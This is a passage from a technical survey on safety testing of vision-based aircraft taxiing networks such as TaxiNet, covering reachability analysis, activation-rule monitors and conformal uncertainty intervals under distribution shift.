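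Training a network on its failures can make it worse, so an engineer should also train a copy on the same number of ordinary images and compare the two. The engineer should then repeat the whole search, because testing only the old failures would miss a decline on other images.

### Why a bad estimate and a bad path are different failures

The VerifAI requirement concerns the aircraft's path, whereas the appearance tests described earlier measure errors on single images. Their results can differ because a controller responds to a sequence of estimates. A brief large error may hardly move the aircraft, but a small error that is always in the same direction can push it steadily to one side.

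The controller described earlier can be used to show this. In the model that Chakraborty and Bansal use, the aircraft moves at 5 m/s and, for small angles, turns by about −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂ degrees each second, where p̂ and θ̂ are the estimated cross-track and heading errors. Suppose the heading estimate is exact and the cross-track estimate is off by e metres. In steps of one second, the true values then change as follows:

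new p = p + 0.087·θ

new θ = θ − 0.74·(p + e) − 0.44·θ

The factor 0.087 is how many metres the aircraft moves sideways in one second for each degree of heading. The aircraft starts on the centre line and parallel to it. The table shows its distance from the line under three patterns of error.

| Error in the cross-track estimate | 2 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m for the first second, then none | 0.64 m | 1.19 m | 0.61 m | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
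| 2 m to the same side throughout | 0.13 m | 0.80 m | 1.68 m | 1.98 m | 2.02 m |
| 2 m, changing sides every second | 0.13 m | 0.08 m | 0.09 m | 0.03 m | 0.04 m |

With a limit of 1.5 m, only the second run fails. The aircraft settles about 2 m from the line because the network's error makes the estimate zero there, so the controller stops correcting. An image test with a tolerance of 3 m would have rejected the network in the first run and accepted the one in the second. The mean absolute error is 2 m in both the second and third runs, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the average signed error does.

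The same mismatch appears in simulations of the real network. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) labelled starting states by whether the error in TaxiNet's estimate exceeded a threshold, and separately by whether the aircraft later left the runway. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some states with large errors and left it from some with small errors. Changing the threshold didn't make the labels agree.

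Practitioners who test self-driving cars describe a similar difficulty. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), one of them explains that tests without feedback make it hard to measure how perception errors affect the rest of the system. Nearly 30% of the study's participants emphasised the lack of dynamic simulation.

### Computing which starting states fail

Random runs are a slow way to find rare failures. Chakraborty and Bansal instead compute the backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft will leave the runway within a fixed time. A state consists of the cross-track error p, the distance along the runway and the heading.

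On the runway they studied, the aircraft is off the runway when |p| reaches 10 m, so the safety margin of a state x is l(x) = 10 − |p|. Let V(x) be the smallest margin at any time in a run that starts at x. In small time steps,

V(x) = min( l(x), V(x′) )

where x′ is the state one step later and V(x′) covers the time that remains. States with V(x) ≤ 0 are in the failing set.

To find x′, the program needs the aircraft's steering command at x. It renders the camera image for x, passes it through the network and stores the resulting command. Chakraborty and Bansal did this for a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 states, then computed V from the stored commands without rendering any more images. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. They estimated that simulating a separate run from every state would take about 67.5 days, because each run needs a new image at every step.

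The result is approximate. Neighbouring grid states were 1.5 m apart along the runway and 0.22 m apart across it, so the method could miss a failure that occurs only between them.

They repeated the computation with perfect position estimates to separate the network's failures from the controller's. The failing set was smaller. The network had added failures mainly near the runway's edges, where little of the runway is in view if the aircraft faces outwards. More failures occurred to the right of the centre line than to the left, because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from that side.

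The failing set was also unusually large near one point on the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal looked at the images from a run that started there and found that the network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line. When they covered the marking with a patch in the runway's colour, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to cause this error. Elsewhere, darkness hid the centre line and caused new failures. A random search needed 145 runs on average to find one failure caused by the marking.

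The 2024 study used a neural network to approximate V, so that time of day and cloud cover could be parameters too. Neither clouds nor the aircraft's evening shadow made much difference, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to an averaging filter applied to the image. The VerifAI study used a different network and different requirements, which may explain why its results seem to contradict these. For example, if a shadow caused the aircraft to veer 3 m sideways, the aircraft would exceed a 1.5 m limit but stay on the runway.

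### A failure detector trained on the results

Once the failing set is known, every image rendered from a state inside it can be labelled as preceding a failure. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, labelled 240,000 images this way, from three runways at 9 am and 9 pm under clear and overcast skies. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the image alone, whereas some guards are built from the position network's activations.

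They tested the classifier at 5 pm on the same three runways and on two new ones, at Newark and San Francisco. It flagged between 90% and 97% of the failing images (its recall). Its accuracy over all images was about 90% at San Francisco and 96% to 98% elsewhere. It often flagged images with misleading runway markings, although nobody had labelled the markings as misleading.

The detector made most of its mistakes near the boundary of the failing set, where almost identical images can have different labels. Because it is itself an image network, it can also fail on unfamiliar images. It missed failures caused by yellow lines on a test runway, since no training runway had them.

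In the 2024 version, average recall rose to 98.0%, and accuracy was 94.3%. A stricter threshold raised recall to 99.2% but lowered accuracy to 89.8%. At San Francisco, accuracy dropped from about 83% to 71%, mostly because of false alarms.

As a fallback, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flagged an image, and could eventually stop. On one runway, this reduced the failing set from 25.75% to 14.83% of the states. Part of that reduction may be temporary, because a slower aircraft can still be on the runway when the 10-second window ends but leave it afterward.

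Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained TaxiNet on its original training data plus images from the failing set. The failing set shrank by 20%, and the average prediction error on another runway fell by 10%, but the new network did worse from some starting states. They compared the new network only with the original, and the VerifAI results suggest that adding the same number of ordinary images might have helped as much.

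### NASA's search for safety boundaries

An engineer who wants to find where a system stops being safe learns little from runs deep inside a safe or unsafe region. Suppose the system works at a starting heading of 0° and fails at 30°, with a single boundary in between. The engineer can locate the boundary to within 0.03° in ten runs by testing the midpoint of the remaining interval each time. Ten random headings would typically narrow it down only to a range of a few degrees.

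SYSAI, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, extends this idea to many parameters. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, describes how SYSAI fits a statistical model to the runs so far, then chooses new runs where they should improve the model most, especially near the predicted safety boundary. It can describe the resulting regions as geometric shapes so that people can understand them. Like the halving method, such a search can miss a small pocket of failures far from any boundary it has found.

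A study by He and colleagues applied SYSAI to another runway-following system in X-Plane, with a network trained on scenes at 9 am. The system was very sensitive to the camera's brightness and contrast settings. With normal settings, the share of successful runs was high from about 9 am to 1 pm, then dropped sharply when the wing's shadow appeared on the runway. This agrees with the VerifAI study, even though success here only required staying within 40 feet (about 12 m) of the centre line.

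In another experiment, they placed a black square 10 pixels wide on the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square had little effect in most places but caused large deviations near the horizon and near the aircraft's front wheel. An engineer who tested only a few random spots could easily have concluded that dirt was harmless.

One run failed because the simulated aircraft ran out of fuel, which had nothing to do with vision, so failed runs need checking before anyone uses them as training data. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann (2024) connect SYSAI to a monitor that works during operation, as part of an effort to meet European guidelines for certifying machine learning in aviation.

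### What a search establishes

A single failed run proves that the simulated system can fail. Successful runs can only limit how often it fails. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent random runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no failures satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million requires three million runs without a failure. Chakraborty and Bansal report six seconds of computing per run, so this would take about 208 days on one machine.

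A smaller test could easily miss the failure involving the misleading runway marking. This failure occurs on average once in 145 runs, so 300 random runs have about a one in eight chance of missing it. About 430 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The bound requires independent runs drawn from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply to scenes chosen by an optimiser. The images within one run depend on each other, so each run counts as a single sample. If the engineer retrains the network, the count of runs restarts at zero.

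The bound also covers only the parameters and ranges in the search. If Fremont and colleagues had started every run in the first 1,000 m of the runway, they would have missed the problem at the intersection, however many runs they did. Similarly, a bound from dry scenes at a single airport does not cover rain or other airports.

The simulator also limits what a search can show. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain when the rain setting was below about 25%, so a search over the full range would have counted dry images as tests in light rain. *LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator. When a study uses only one simulator, peculiarities in its rendering can affect the whole set of results.

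### Generated images and real flights

Some recent work replaces the renderer with a generative image model. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, a small network produces the camera image from the vehicle's state and a few physical conditions, such as lighting. The procedure divides the starting states into cells and samples each cell for failures. If it finds none, a verifier tries to prove that every state in the cell is safe under every combination of those conditions. Such a proof also covers the points between samples, where the 3/n bound still allows failures.

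On an emergency braking task with greyscale images, an earlier verifier left 38% of the state space unresolved. The new procedure resolved all of it, either proving each cell safe or finding a failure there. With colour images, it resolved over 80%. For aircraft taxiing, the paper tests only how closely the generated images match the simulator's. The guarantees cover the generated images, so they hold for a real camera only to the extent that those images match what the camera would produce.

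*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a generative model to produce sequences of observation errors that lead to collisions. It measures how often the generated sequences cause a collision and how much of the range of possible failures they cover. Coverage matters because a search could find many collisions of the same kind and miss all the others.

Real flights can show how far to trust a simulator's images. *FalconGym* (2025) compares a drone's pose estimates in a photorealistic simulator with those in the real world. After a filter combined the estimates with motion-sensor data, the average error was 26 cm in the simulator and 27.3 cm in the real world. However, the filter may hide differences between the raw estimates.

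In *Vision-in-the-loop Simulation for Deep Monocular Pose Estimation of UAV in Ocean Environment* (2025), a real drone flies in an indoor laboratory while its pose network receives rendered images of a ship at sea, so the flight dynamics are real. The measured pose errors include errors from both the rendering and the network.

Full comparisons are difficult outdoors or in simple test halls because the true position is often unknown. *FalconWing* (2025) used powder on the landing gear of a small fixed-wing aircraft to measure where it touched down in ten landings. It then replayed the ten attempts in a simulator, where the vision-based controller landed an average of 0.37 m from the centre line and a controller given the true state landed 0.15 m from it. The second controller could not fly the real aircraft because the true state was not measured.

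To check whether failures found in a simulator also occur in reality, an engineer would have to recreate some of the failing scenes, for example by taxiing a real aircraft under a clear sky at 2 pm with its shadow in view and a pilot ready to take over. Similar average errors on ordinary flights in the simulator and in reality are not enough to show this.

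## Rules on activations that predict correct and incorrect outputs

A simulator search describes failures by scene parameters, such as the starting position or the time of day. In operation, a monitor (a component that decides whether to use the network's output) may not have access to these parameters, but it can read the network's activations for the current image. An activation rule is a condition on those activations that is associated with correct outputs, or with incorrect ones, on a set of labelled images. Some papers call such a rule a network invariant, a term unrelated to an output's invariance to lighting or colour.

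### Extracting a rule

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that automates it.

An engineer runs the network on labelled images and stores the activations of one or more layers, usually close to the output. The engineer marks each output as correct if its error is within the tolerance and incorrect otherwise, then trains a decision tree to predict the mark from the activations. The tree sorts the images by comparing one neuron's activation with a threshold at each branch. Training chooses the neurons and thresholds that best separate correct outputs from incorrect ones.

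A leaf of the tree is pure if all the images in it have the same mark. The conditions along the path to a pure leaf form a rule, and the number of images in the leaf is the rule's support. The engineer keeps the rules with enough support.

Suppose a ball network has two neurons, A and B, in its last hidden layer, and the tolerance is 0.5 m.

| Image | A | B | Error | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 m | correct |
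| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 m | correct |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 m | correct |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 m | correct |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 m | incorrect |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 m | incorrect |
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 m | correct |
| 8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 m | incorrect |

The best first question is whether A is at most 1.25, halfway between images 4 and 5. All four images below that threshold are correct. Among the others, a threshold of 1.45 on B separates image 7 from the three incorrect ones. The tree therefore has three pure leaves:

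- A ≤ 1.25: correct, with a support of 4
- A > 1.25 and B ≤ 1.45: incorrect, with a support of 3
- A > 1.25 and B > 1.45: correct, with a support of 1

Requiring a support of at least 2 removes the last rule, so a monitor can't classify the outputs for new images with high values of both A and B. Prophecy's monitor labels such outputs "uncertain" instead of "correct" or "incorrect". *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment (A Comparative and Replicability Study)* (2024) compares Prophecy with two other methods for judging outputs in deployment, and finds that only Prophecy can handle both images and tabular data without modification.

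A pure rule has no exceptions among the images it came from, because the engineer discards every leaf that has one. The engineer therefore has to measure the rule's quality on other images. Precision is the share of images satisfying the rule that have the predicted mark. Recall is the share of all images with that mark that satisfy the rule. For example, a network might give incorrect outputs on 40 of 100 new images. If a rule for incorrect outputs applies to 30 of the 100 images, and the output is incorrect on 24 of those, the rule's precision is 80% (24 of 30) and its recall is 60% (24 of 40).

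A monitor that rejects images matching a rule for incorrect outputs will miss many failures if the rule has low recall. Low recall is usually safer in a rule for correct outputs, where a monitor that accepts only matching images will reject many good estimates.

A rule can be much less precise on new images than on the images used to extract it. In the *Prophecy* paper, Gopinath and colleagues extracted rules from CLIP as it classified photographs of cars and trucks. They had 263,168 activations per image but only 497 images in total, so the decision tree could easily find thresholds that separated the training images by chance. One rule applied to 277 training images, all of which CLIP classified correctly, but its precision on the test images was 67.0%.

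The published counts and recall figures imply that 100 of the 149 test images (67.1%) were classified correctly, so the rule for correct outputs was no better than choosing test images at random. The rule for incorrect outputs had a precision of 36.4%, compared with the 32.9% of test images that were misclassified. The test figures don't support using these rules in a monitor, although the paper describes them as showing potential.

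### Proved rules and observed rules

Some rules can be proved for all inputs that satisfy them. In their 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues use a network that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs two scores. Its first layer has two neurons:

N₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and N₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

A neuron is on if its value is above zero and off otherwise. The property of interest is that the first score is higher than the second.

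| Input (x₁, x₂) | N₁ | N₂ | First score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The data suggest that the first score is higher whenever N₁ is on and N₂ is off. Two examples are weak evidence, but we can prove this from the network's weights. When N₁ is positive and N₂ is zero, the two neurons of the next layer have the values max(0, 0.5N₁) = 0.5N₁ and max(0, −0.5N₁) = 0. The final layer turns these into scores of 0.5N₁ and −0.5N₁, so the first score is higher for every input that fits the pattern.

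For larger networks, a verifier has to find the proof, and it often succeeds only for a narrower rule. Gopinath and colleagues studied ACAS XU, a collision-avoidance network for drones whose inputs are a few numbers such as distance and speed. One rule for the output "clear of conflict" had a support of 109,417 out of 384,221 inputs. To prove a known safety property with this rule, they had to add conditions until it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. With the narrower rule, the proof took 7 minutes instead of 31.

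Prophecy instead tries to prove a rule only within the range of values that each input and neuron takes across the images that support the rule. If this fails, it tries smaller regions, down to one that contains a single image. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. For a rule for the digit 2, it ruled out six of the nine other digits, but the verifier ran out of time on the remaining three.

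These proofs establish what the network will output, but not whether that output is correct. An engineer could prove that a position regressor outputs a value between −1 m and 1 m whenever certain neurons are on, but not that the value is within 1 m of the true position, because the network's equations don't include the true position. Prophecy learned its digit rules from correctly classified images, but the verifier checked only which digit the network would output. Without a mathematical model of how positions produce images, engineers can only test a rule about correctness on labelled examples.

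### The TaxiNet guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues used observed rules as a monitor for the 24-layer TaxiNet network. They had no access to its training data, so they extracted the rules from a separate set of 5,554 labelled test images. They used the tolerances given earlier for a single estimate, 1.0 m and 5°. The decision tree could use 160 neurons in three fully connected layers. One rule for incorrect outputs has eight conditions on seven neurons and a support of 755.

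They kept only the rules that predicted incorrect outputs and had support above a threshold, then applied them to the 11,108 images on which they had measured the network's errors. The guard rejected every image that satisfied any of these rules, which was 1,983 images, or about 18%.

| | All 11,108 images | 9,125 accepted images | 1,983 rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-track mistake | 1.185 m | 1.07 m | about 1.7 m |
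| Mean heading mistake | 7.86° | 6.39° | about 14.6° |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The guard did better than random rejection, which would have left the averages about the same. But the mean errors on the accepted images, 1.07 m and 6.39°, still exceed the tolerances of 1.0 m and 5°.

The paper's coarser results give some idea of how many bad estimates the guard let through, which these averages don't show. Păsăreanu and colleagues also sorted the headings into three classes, one for straight ahead and one for each side. The network chose the wrong class for 3,333 images. The guard rejected 1,143 of these, or 34%, along with 840 images that the network had classified correctly. It did little to reduce one common mistake. When the aircraft was moderately far to the left of the centre line, the network placed it in the centre class in 63% of all such images and 56% of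 those the guard accepted.

In the model of the whole system, the aircraft takes another picture after each rejection and stops after ten rejections in a row. The guard lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway, and the probability of stopping was very small. However, the model gives every picture a 17.9% chance of rejection, independent of the one before, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is only about 3 in 100 million. Pictures taken moments apart are almost identical, so whatever caused the first rejection would probably cause the next, and the aircraft would stop more often than the model predicts.

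### Rules for named image features

A rule that predicts incorrect outputs doesn't identify what is wrong with the image. In 2023, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and other researchers introduced feature-guided analysis, which uses the same decision trees but replaces the label "correct" or "incorrect" with a property that a person can see, such as a shadow on the runway. The resulting rules link particular activations to a description that can appear in a written requirement.

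*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the original results for TaxiNet, which came from 450 annotated images. Every rule had 100% precision on its training images. The table shows the results on the test images.

| Feature | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|
| Centre line present | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| Centre line absent | 100.0% | 12.0% |
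| Shadow present | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| Shadow absent | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Dark skid marks | 94.4% | 43.5% |
| Light skid marks | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| No skid marks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aircraft left of the line | 100.0% | 75.2% |
| Aircraft right of the line | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Aircraft on the line | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Heading away from the line | 62.2% | 90.6% |
| Heading towards the line | 73.9% | 16.5% |

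The rule for images without skid marks failed completely. Formica and colleagues explain that only five training images satisfied it and that the test set probably contained very few such images. They exclude this rule from their comparison. The rule for an aircraft on the line was also wrong in more than six of seven cases where it applied.

The rule for a missing centre line would be the most useful in a monitor, because Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet steered the aircraft off the runway where an intersection hid the line. When this rule applied to a test image, the line was missing, but the rule detected only 12% of the images with a missing line.

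Boeing's TaxiNet data are proprietary, so Formica and colleagues repeated the method on two other datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of microscope images of lymphoma, a type of cancer.

| Images | Rules | Average test precision | Average test recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, original study | 12 | 76.7% | 61.9% |
| Driving scenes, original study | 8 | 74.3% | 32.1% |
| Digits, replication | 14 | 99.6% | 60.3% |
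| Lymphoma, replication | 6 | 99.4% | 46.1% |

The higher precision in the replication may not carry over to position regressors, because the features there were the networks' own output classes or groups of them. For example, "circle" meant the digits 0, 6, 8 and 9. A network trained to distinguish digits has to represent these features. TaxiNet was not trained to identify shadows or skid marks, so it may not represent them.

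Formica and colleagues also used easier images. They removed misclassified images before building the trees, and of the lymphoma images, they kept only those that an existing network had classified with a score above 95%. They had far more examples too, about 6,000 training images per digit.

Recall depended heavily on the network. On the digits, average recall ranged from 60% to 82% across three networks, while precision stayed above 99%. Average recall for one lymphoma network varied between 67% and 90% when it was retrained on different parts of the data. A rule refers to particular neurons, so an engineer has to extract new rules after each retraining and can't assume they will cover as many images as the old ones.

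*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) increases recall by joining several rules with "or". Each image reaches only one leaf of a tree, so the recalls of rules from the same tree add up. In the paper's example, 4,000 images have a certain feature. One rule finds 2,900 of them with 31 false alarms, and another finds the remaining 1,100 with 221 false alarms. Together, the rules have 100% recall and 94.1% precision, which is between their individual precisions of 98.9% and 83.3%.

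In their experiments, joining the ten rules with the highest recall raised test recall by 26 percentage points on the digits and 31 on the lymphoma images, while precision fell by less than one point on each. The experiments used the same two collections as the replication, so they don't show whether the method would find more of the runway images without a centre line.

### What happens to the rules after a distribution shift

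None of the experiments above tests rules under conditions different from those in which they were extracted. Păsăreanu and colleagues say their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of images, and they leave distribution shifts to future research. Prophecy also requires data representative of the network's normal inputs. The results are therefore not direct evidence that a rule extracted on clear days still works at dusk, and there are several reasons it might not.

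In the ball example, image 8 has A = 2.3 and B = 0.5. A monitor rejects the output because A is above the threshold of 1.25. If fog halved both activations, A would fall to 1.15 and the monitor would accept the output as correct, even though the image would be harder to read. Kang and colleagues found that features often shrink like this on unfamiliar images. The rule has no lower limit on A and no condition on B, so it covers many combinations of the two that never occurred in the labelled images.

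The engineer could also require each neuron to stay within the range it had on the supporting images, as Prophecy does for its proofs. For neuron A, that range is 0.2 to 0.9, so the monitor would reject the foggy image. It would also reject more of the ordinary images and partly become a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

No rule can separate two scenes if the layer has lost the information that distinguishes them. In the earlier example of a layer that keeps only a ball's width in pixels, any rule gives the same mark to a small ball nearby and a large one far away that appears equally wide, although the network can't be right about both. If the labelled images include only 20 cm balls, the rule for correct outputs can have perfect precision on held-out images and still accept the wrong distance for every 40 cm ball. Adding labelled images of the larger balls would make the leaf impure, and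 the engineer would discard the rule.

Precision can also fall when the rule works as well as before but the network makes more errors. Suppose a rule for correct outputs accepts 80% of correct estimates and 10% of incorrect ones. If 100 of 1,000 estimates are incorrect, the rule accepts 720 correct and 10 incorrect estimates, so 1.4% of the accepted estimates are wrong. If 500 are incorrect at dusk, it accepts 400 correct and 50 incorrect estimates, so 11% of the accepted estimates are wrong.

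An engineer can measure these effects with the images from an appearance test. The rules and thresholds extracted from familiar images must not change. For each new condition, the engineer should report the share of images rejected, the share of accepted estimates outside the tolerance, and that second share when the same number of images is rejected at random. If a rule does no better than random rejection at dusk, it provides no protection in that condition, even if it was precise by day.

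## Error bars and intervals for each prediction

An activation rule accepts or rejects each output, but a controller may also need an estimate of how large the error could be. A position regressor can attach an error bar to each output, such as 5.0 m ± 0.4 m. The usual methods learn the size of these bars from labelled images, so the bars are trustworthy on similar images but can be far too narrow on others.

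### A network that outputs its own spread

An engineer can give the network a second output for each coordinate. The first, μ(x), is the estimated position, and the second, σ(x), is an estimate of the standard deviation of its error. Training then minimises the average Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one image is

ℓ = (y − μ(x))² / 2σ(x)² + ln σ(x) + ½ ln 2π

The first term is large when σ is small compared with the error, and the second grows with σ. The table shows the two terms for an error of 2 m.

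| σ | First term | ln σ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 8.00 | −0.69 | 7.31 |
| 1 m | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 m | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 4 m | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.51 |

The sum is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. Over many similar images, the best σ is their root-mean-square error, so the network can learn to give distant or blurred balls wider error bars. If the errors follow a normal distribution, μ ± 1.64σ contains the true position 90% of the time.

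Training a network to predict positions and their spread σ together can make the position estimates worse, because a large σ reduces the influence of an image's error on the weights. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, avoid this by freezing the weights of a finished keypoint network and training only additional layers that output a spread for each keypoint. The keypoint positions don't change, so a developer who has already validated them doesn't have to do so again.

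On an unfamiliar image, σ(x) can be as wrong as μ(x), since both come from the same features. If a 40 cm ball is 5 m away, a network that follows the size rule predicts 2.5 m. It also outputs the small σ it learned for balls at 2.5 m, although the error is now 2.5 m. Klushyn and colleagues describe their learned spread as specific to the conditions in the training data. On heavily blurred images, the network may instead output the constant prediction with a large σ that Kang and colleagues observed.

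### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random seeds. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, give the usual way to combine M networks that each output a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ:

μ̂ = (1/M) Σ μᵢ

σ̂² = (1/M) Σ [ (μᵢ − μ̂)² + σᵢ² ]

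The σᵢ² terms are the noise that each network learned to expect, and the squared differences measure how much the networks disagree.

Suppose five networks all agree on the training balls and output a σ of 0.1 m. For the 40 cm ball at 5 m, three of them follow the size rule and output 2.5 m, and two follow the height rule and output 5 m. The mean is 3.5 m and σ̂ is 1.23 m, so the 90% interval runs from 1.5 m to 5.5 m and contains the true distance. But if all five follow the size rule, they all output 2.5 m, and the interval runs from 2.3 m to 2.7 m. It is as narrow as the intervals for the training balls, and it misses the true distance.

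An ensemble can detect an unfamiliar input only when its members disagree on it. D'Amour and colleagues found many cases where networks trained from different random seeds disagree. But Schott and colleagues found that different networks tend to make similar errors on positions outside the training range.

### What calibration means for regression

The coverage of a set of intervals is the share of images whose true position lies inside the interval. 90% intervals are calibrated if their coverage is 90% and overconfident if it is lower. A stricter definition of calibration applies to the whole predicted distribution and requires that, for every probability ρ, the true position falls below the predicted ρ-quantile in a share ρ of cases.

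A calibrated network can still be useless. If balls are equally likely to be anywhere from 2 m to 10 m away, a network that ignores the image and always outputs 6 m ± 3.6 m has exactly 90% coverage. Engineers therefore also report sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are.

Coverage is also an average. If half the balls are near and half are far, 100% coverage on the near ones and 80% on the far ones gives 90% overall.

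Intervals can have the wrong coverage even when the predicted spreads match the average size of the errors. Klushyn and colleagues tested their method on photographs of people, where the network sometimes confuses the left and right legs. Such mistakes make very large errors more common than they would be under a normal distribution. With one of their networks, rescaling the spreads on held-out data made them match the errors' variance better, but the paper's measure of coverage error rose from 0.025 to 0.060. Replacing the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability, reduced it to 0.002.

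### Split conformal intervals

Split conformal prediction sets the width of the intervals without assuming any particular distribution of errors. For 90% intervals, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Train the network and freeze it.
2. Run it on 99 labelled images that played no part in training, and record the absolute error on each.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 1.4 m.
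4. Attach ±1.4 m to every later prediction. An output of 5.0 m becomes an interval from 3.6 m to 6.4 m.

The guarantee holds if the 99 earlier errors and the error on a new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is at most 1.4 m.

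With n held-out errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the engineer sets the interval's width using the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. A 95% interval requires at least 19 errors. The method works however inaccurate the network is, because larger errors lead to wider intervals.

Every interval in this version has the same width. If the network also outputs σ(x), the engineer can divide each held-out error by its σ before sorting. If the 90th smallest ratio is 1.9, the interval for a new image is μ(x) ± 1.9σ(x). The counting argument still holds, and images with a larger σ get wider intervals.

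### How a shift breaks the guarantee

Suppose that 62 of the 99 held-out errors, all from daytime images, were 0.7 m or less, and that every error doubles at dusk. An interval of ±1.4 m then contains the true position only if the daytime error would have been 0.7 m or less, so coverage falls from 90% to about 62%. A changed cue can reduce coverage further. With 40 cm balls on the floor, the size rule outputs half the true distance, so the interval misses every ball more than 2.8 m away.

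Exchangeability can also fail without any change in conditions, if the images held out for calibration are too similar to the training images. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) show this in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, using models that predict an aircraft engine's remaining life from simulated sensor records. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, split conformal intervals meant to cover 95% of cases covered 96% on new engines. When they set aside random rows, so that the same engine appeared in both training and calibration, overall coverage fell to 90%, and coverage in the worst group fell from 90% to 78%.

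An engineer with video from a taxiing aircraft should hold out whole runs, preferably many, because 99 frames from one run are much less informative than one frame from each of 99 runs.

### Weighted conformal intervals

If the engineer knows how the images in use differ from the held-out ones, a weighted version can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced it in 2019. Each held-out image xᵢ receives a weight

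wᵢ = p_use(xᵢ) / p_held-out(xᵢ)

This density ratio is how much more common such images are in use than in the held-out data. The new image gets a weight w_new in the same way, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If eᵢ is the error on held-out image i, the half-width is the smallest held-out error q for which

Σ wᵢ over all i with eᵢ ≤ q ≥ 0.9 · (Σ wᵢ + w_new)

When all weights are 1 and there are 99 held-out images, the right side is 90, which gives the 90th smallest error as before.

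Suppose the held-out images are 80% daytime and 20% dusk, but the aircraft will operate at dusk 80% of the time. Each daytime image gets a weight of 0.25 and each dusk image a weight of 4. With 79 daytime images, 20 dusk images and a new dusk image, the weights total 103.75, and 90% of that is 93.4. If every dusk error is larger than every daytime error, the daytime images contribute 19.75 and it takes 19 dusk images to reach 93.4, so the half-width is the 19th smallest dusk error.

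With only two dusk images among the 99, each would have a weight of 40. The new image would account for 29% of the total weight, so the weights of the held-out images could not add up to 90%. The interval would be infinite, and the method would give no usable bound on the error.

Engineers rarely know the density ratio for camera images. They can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish held-out images from unlabelled images recorded in use. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image probability p of having been recorded in use, the estimated ratio for that image is p/(1 − p). Engineers must first collect images under the new conditions, and errors in the classifier's probabilities lead to errors in the weights.

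Even exact weights can correct a shift only if the same image still implies the same distribution of positions. Swapping small balls for large ones can break this condition, because balls of different sizes can look identical at different distances. Weighting also fails if the ball rolls to 15 m but no held-out image shows it beyond 10 m. The weight is then infinite, and the only correct response is to abstain.

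### Measured coverage under shift

The most relevant comparison for position regressors is still the 2023 study by Gustafsson and colleagues, who trained networks on 64 × 64 pixel images to output a single number, such as the angle of a rendered chair or the number of cells in a microscope image. They compared five ways to compute an interval for each prediction: conformal prediction, a Gaussian output, quantile regression (which predicts the ends of the interval directly) and two kinds of ensemble. They adjusted all the intervals to contain the true value for exactly 90% of a validation set from the training distribution, then measured coverage on test images.

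| Task | Shift in the test images | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Chair angle, cell count | none | about 90% |
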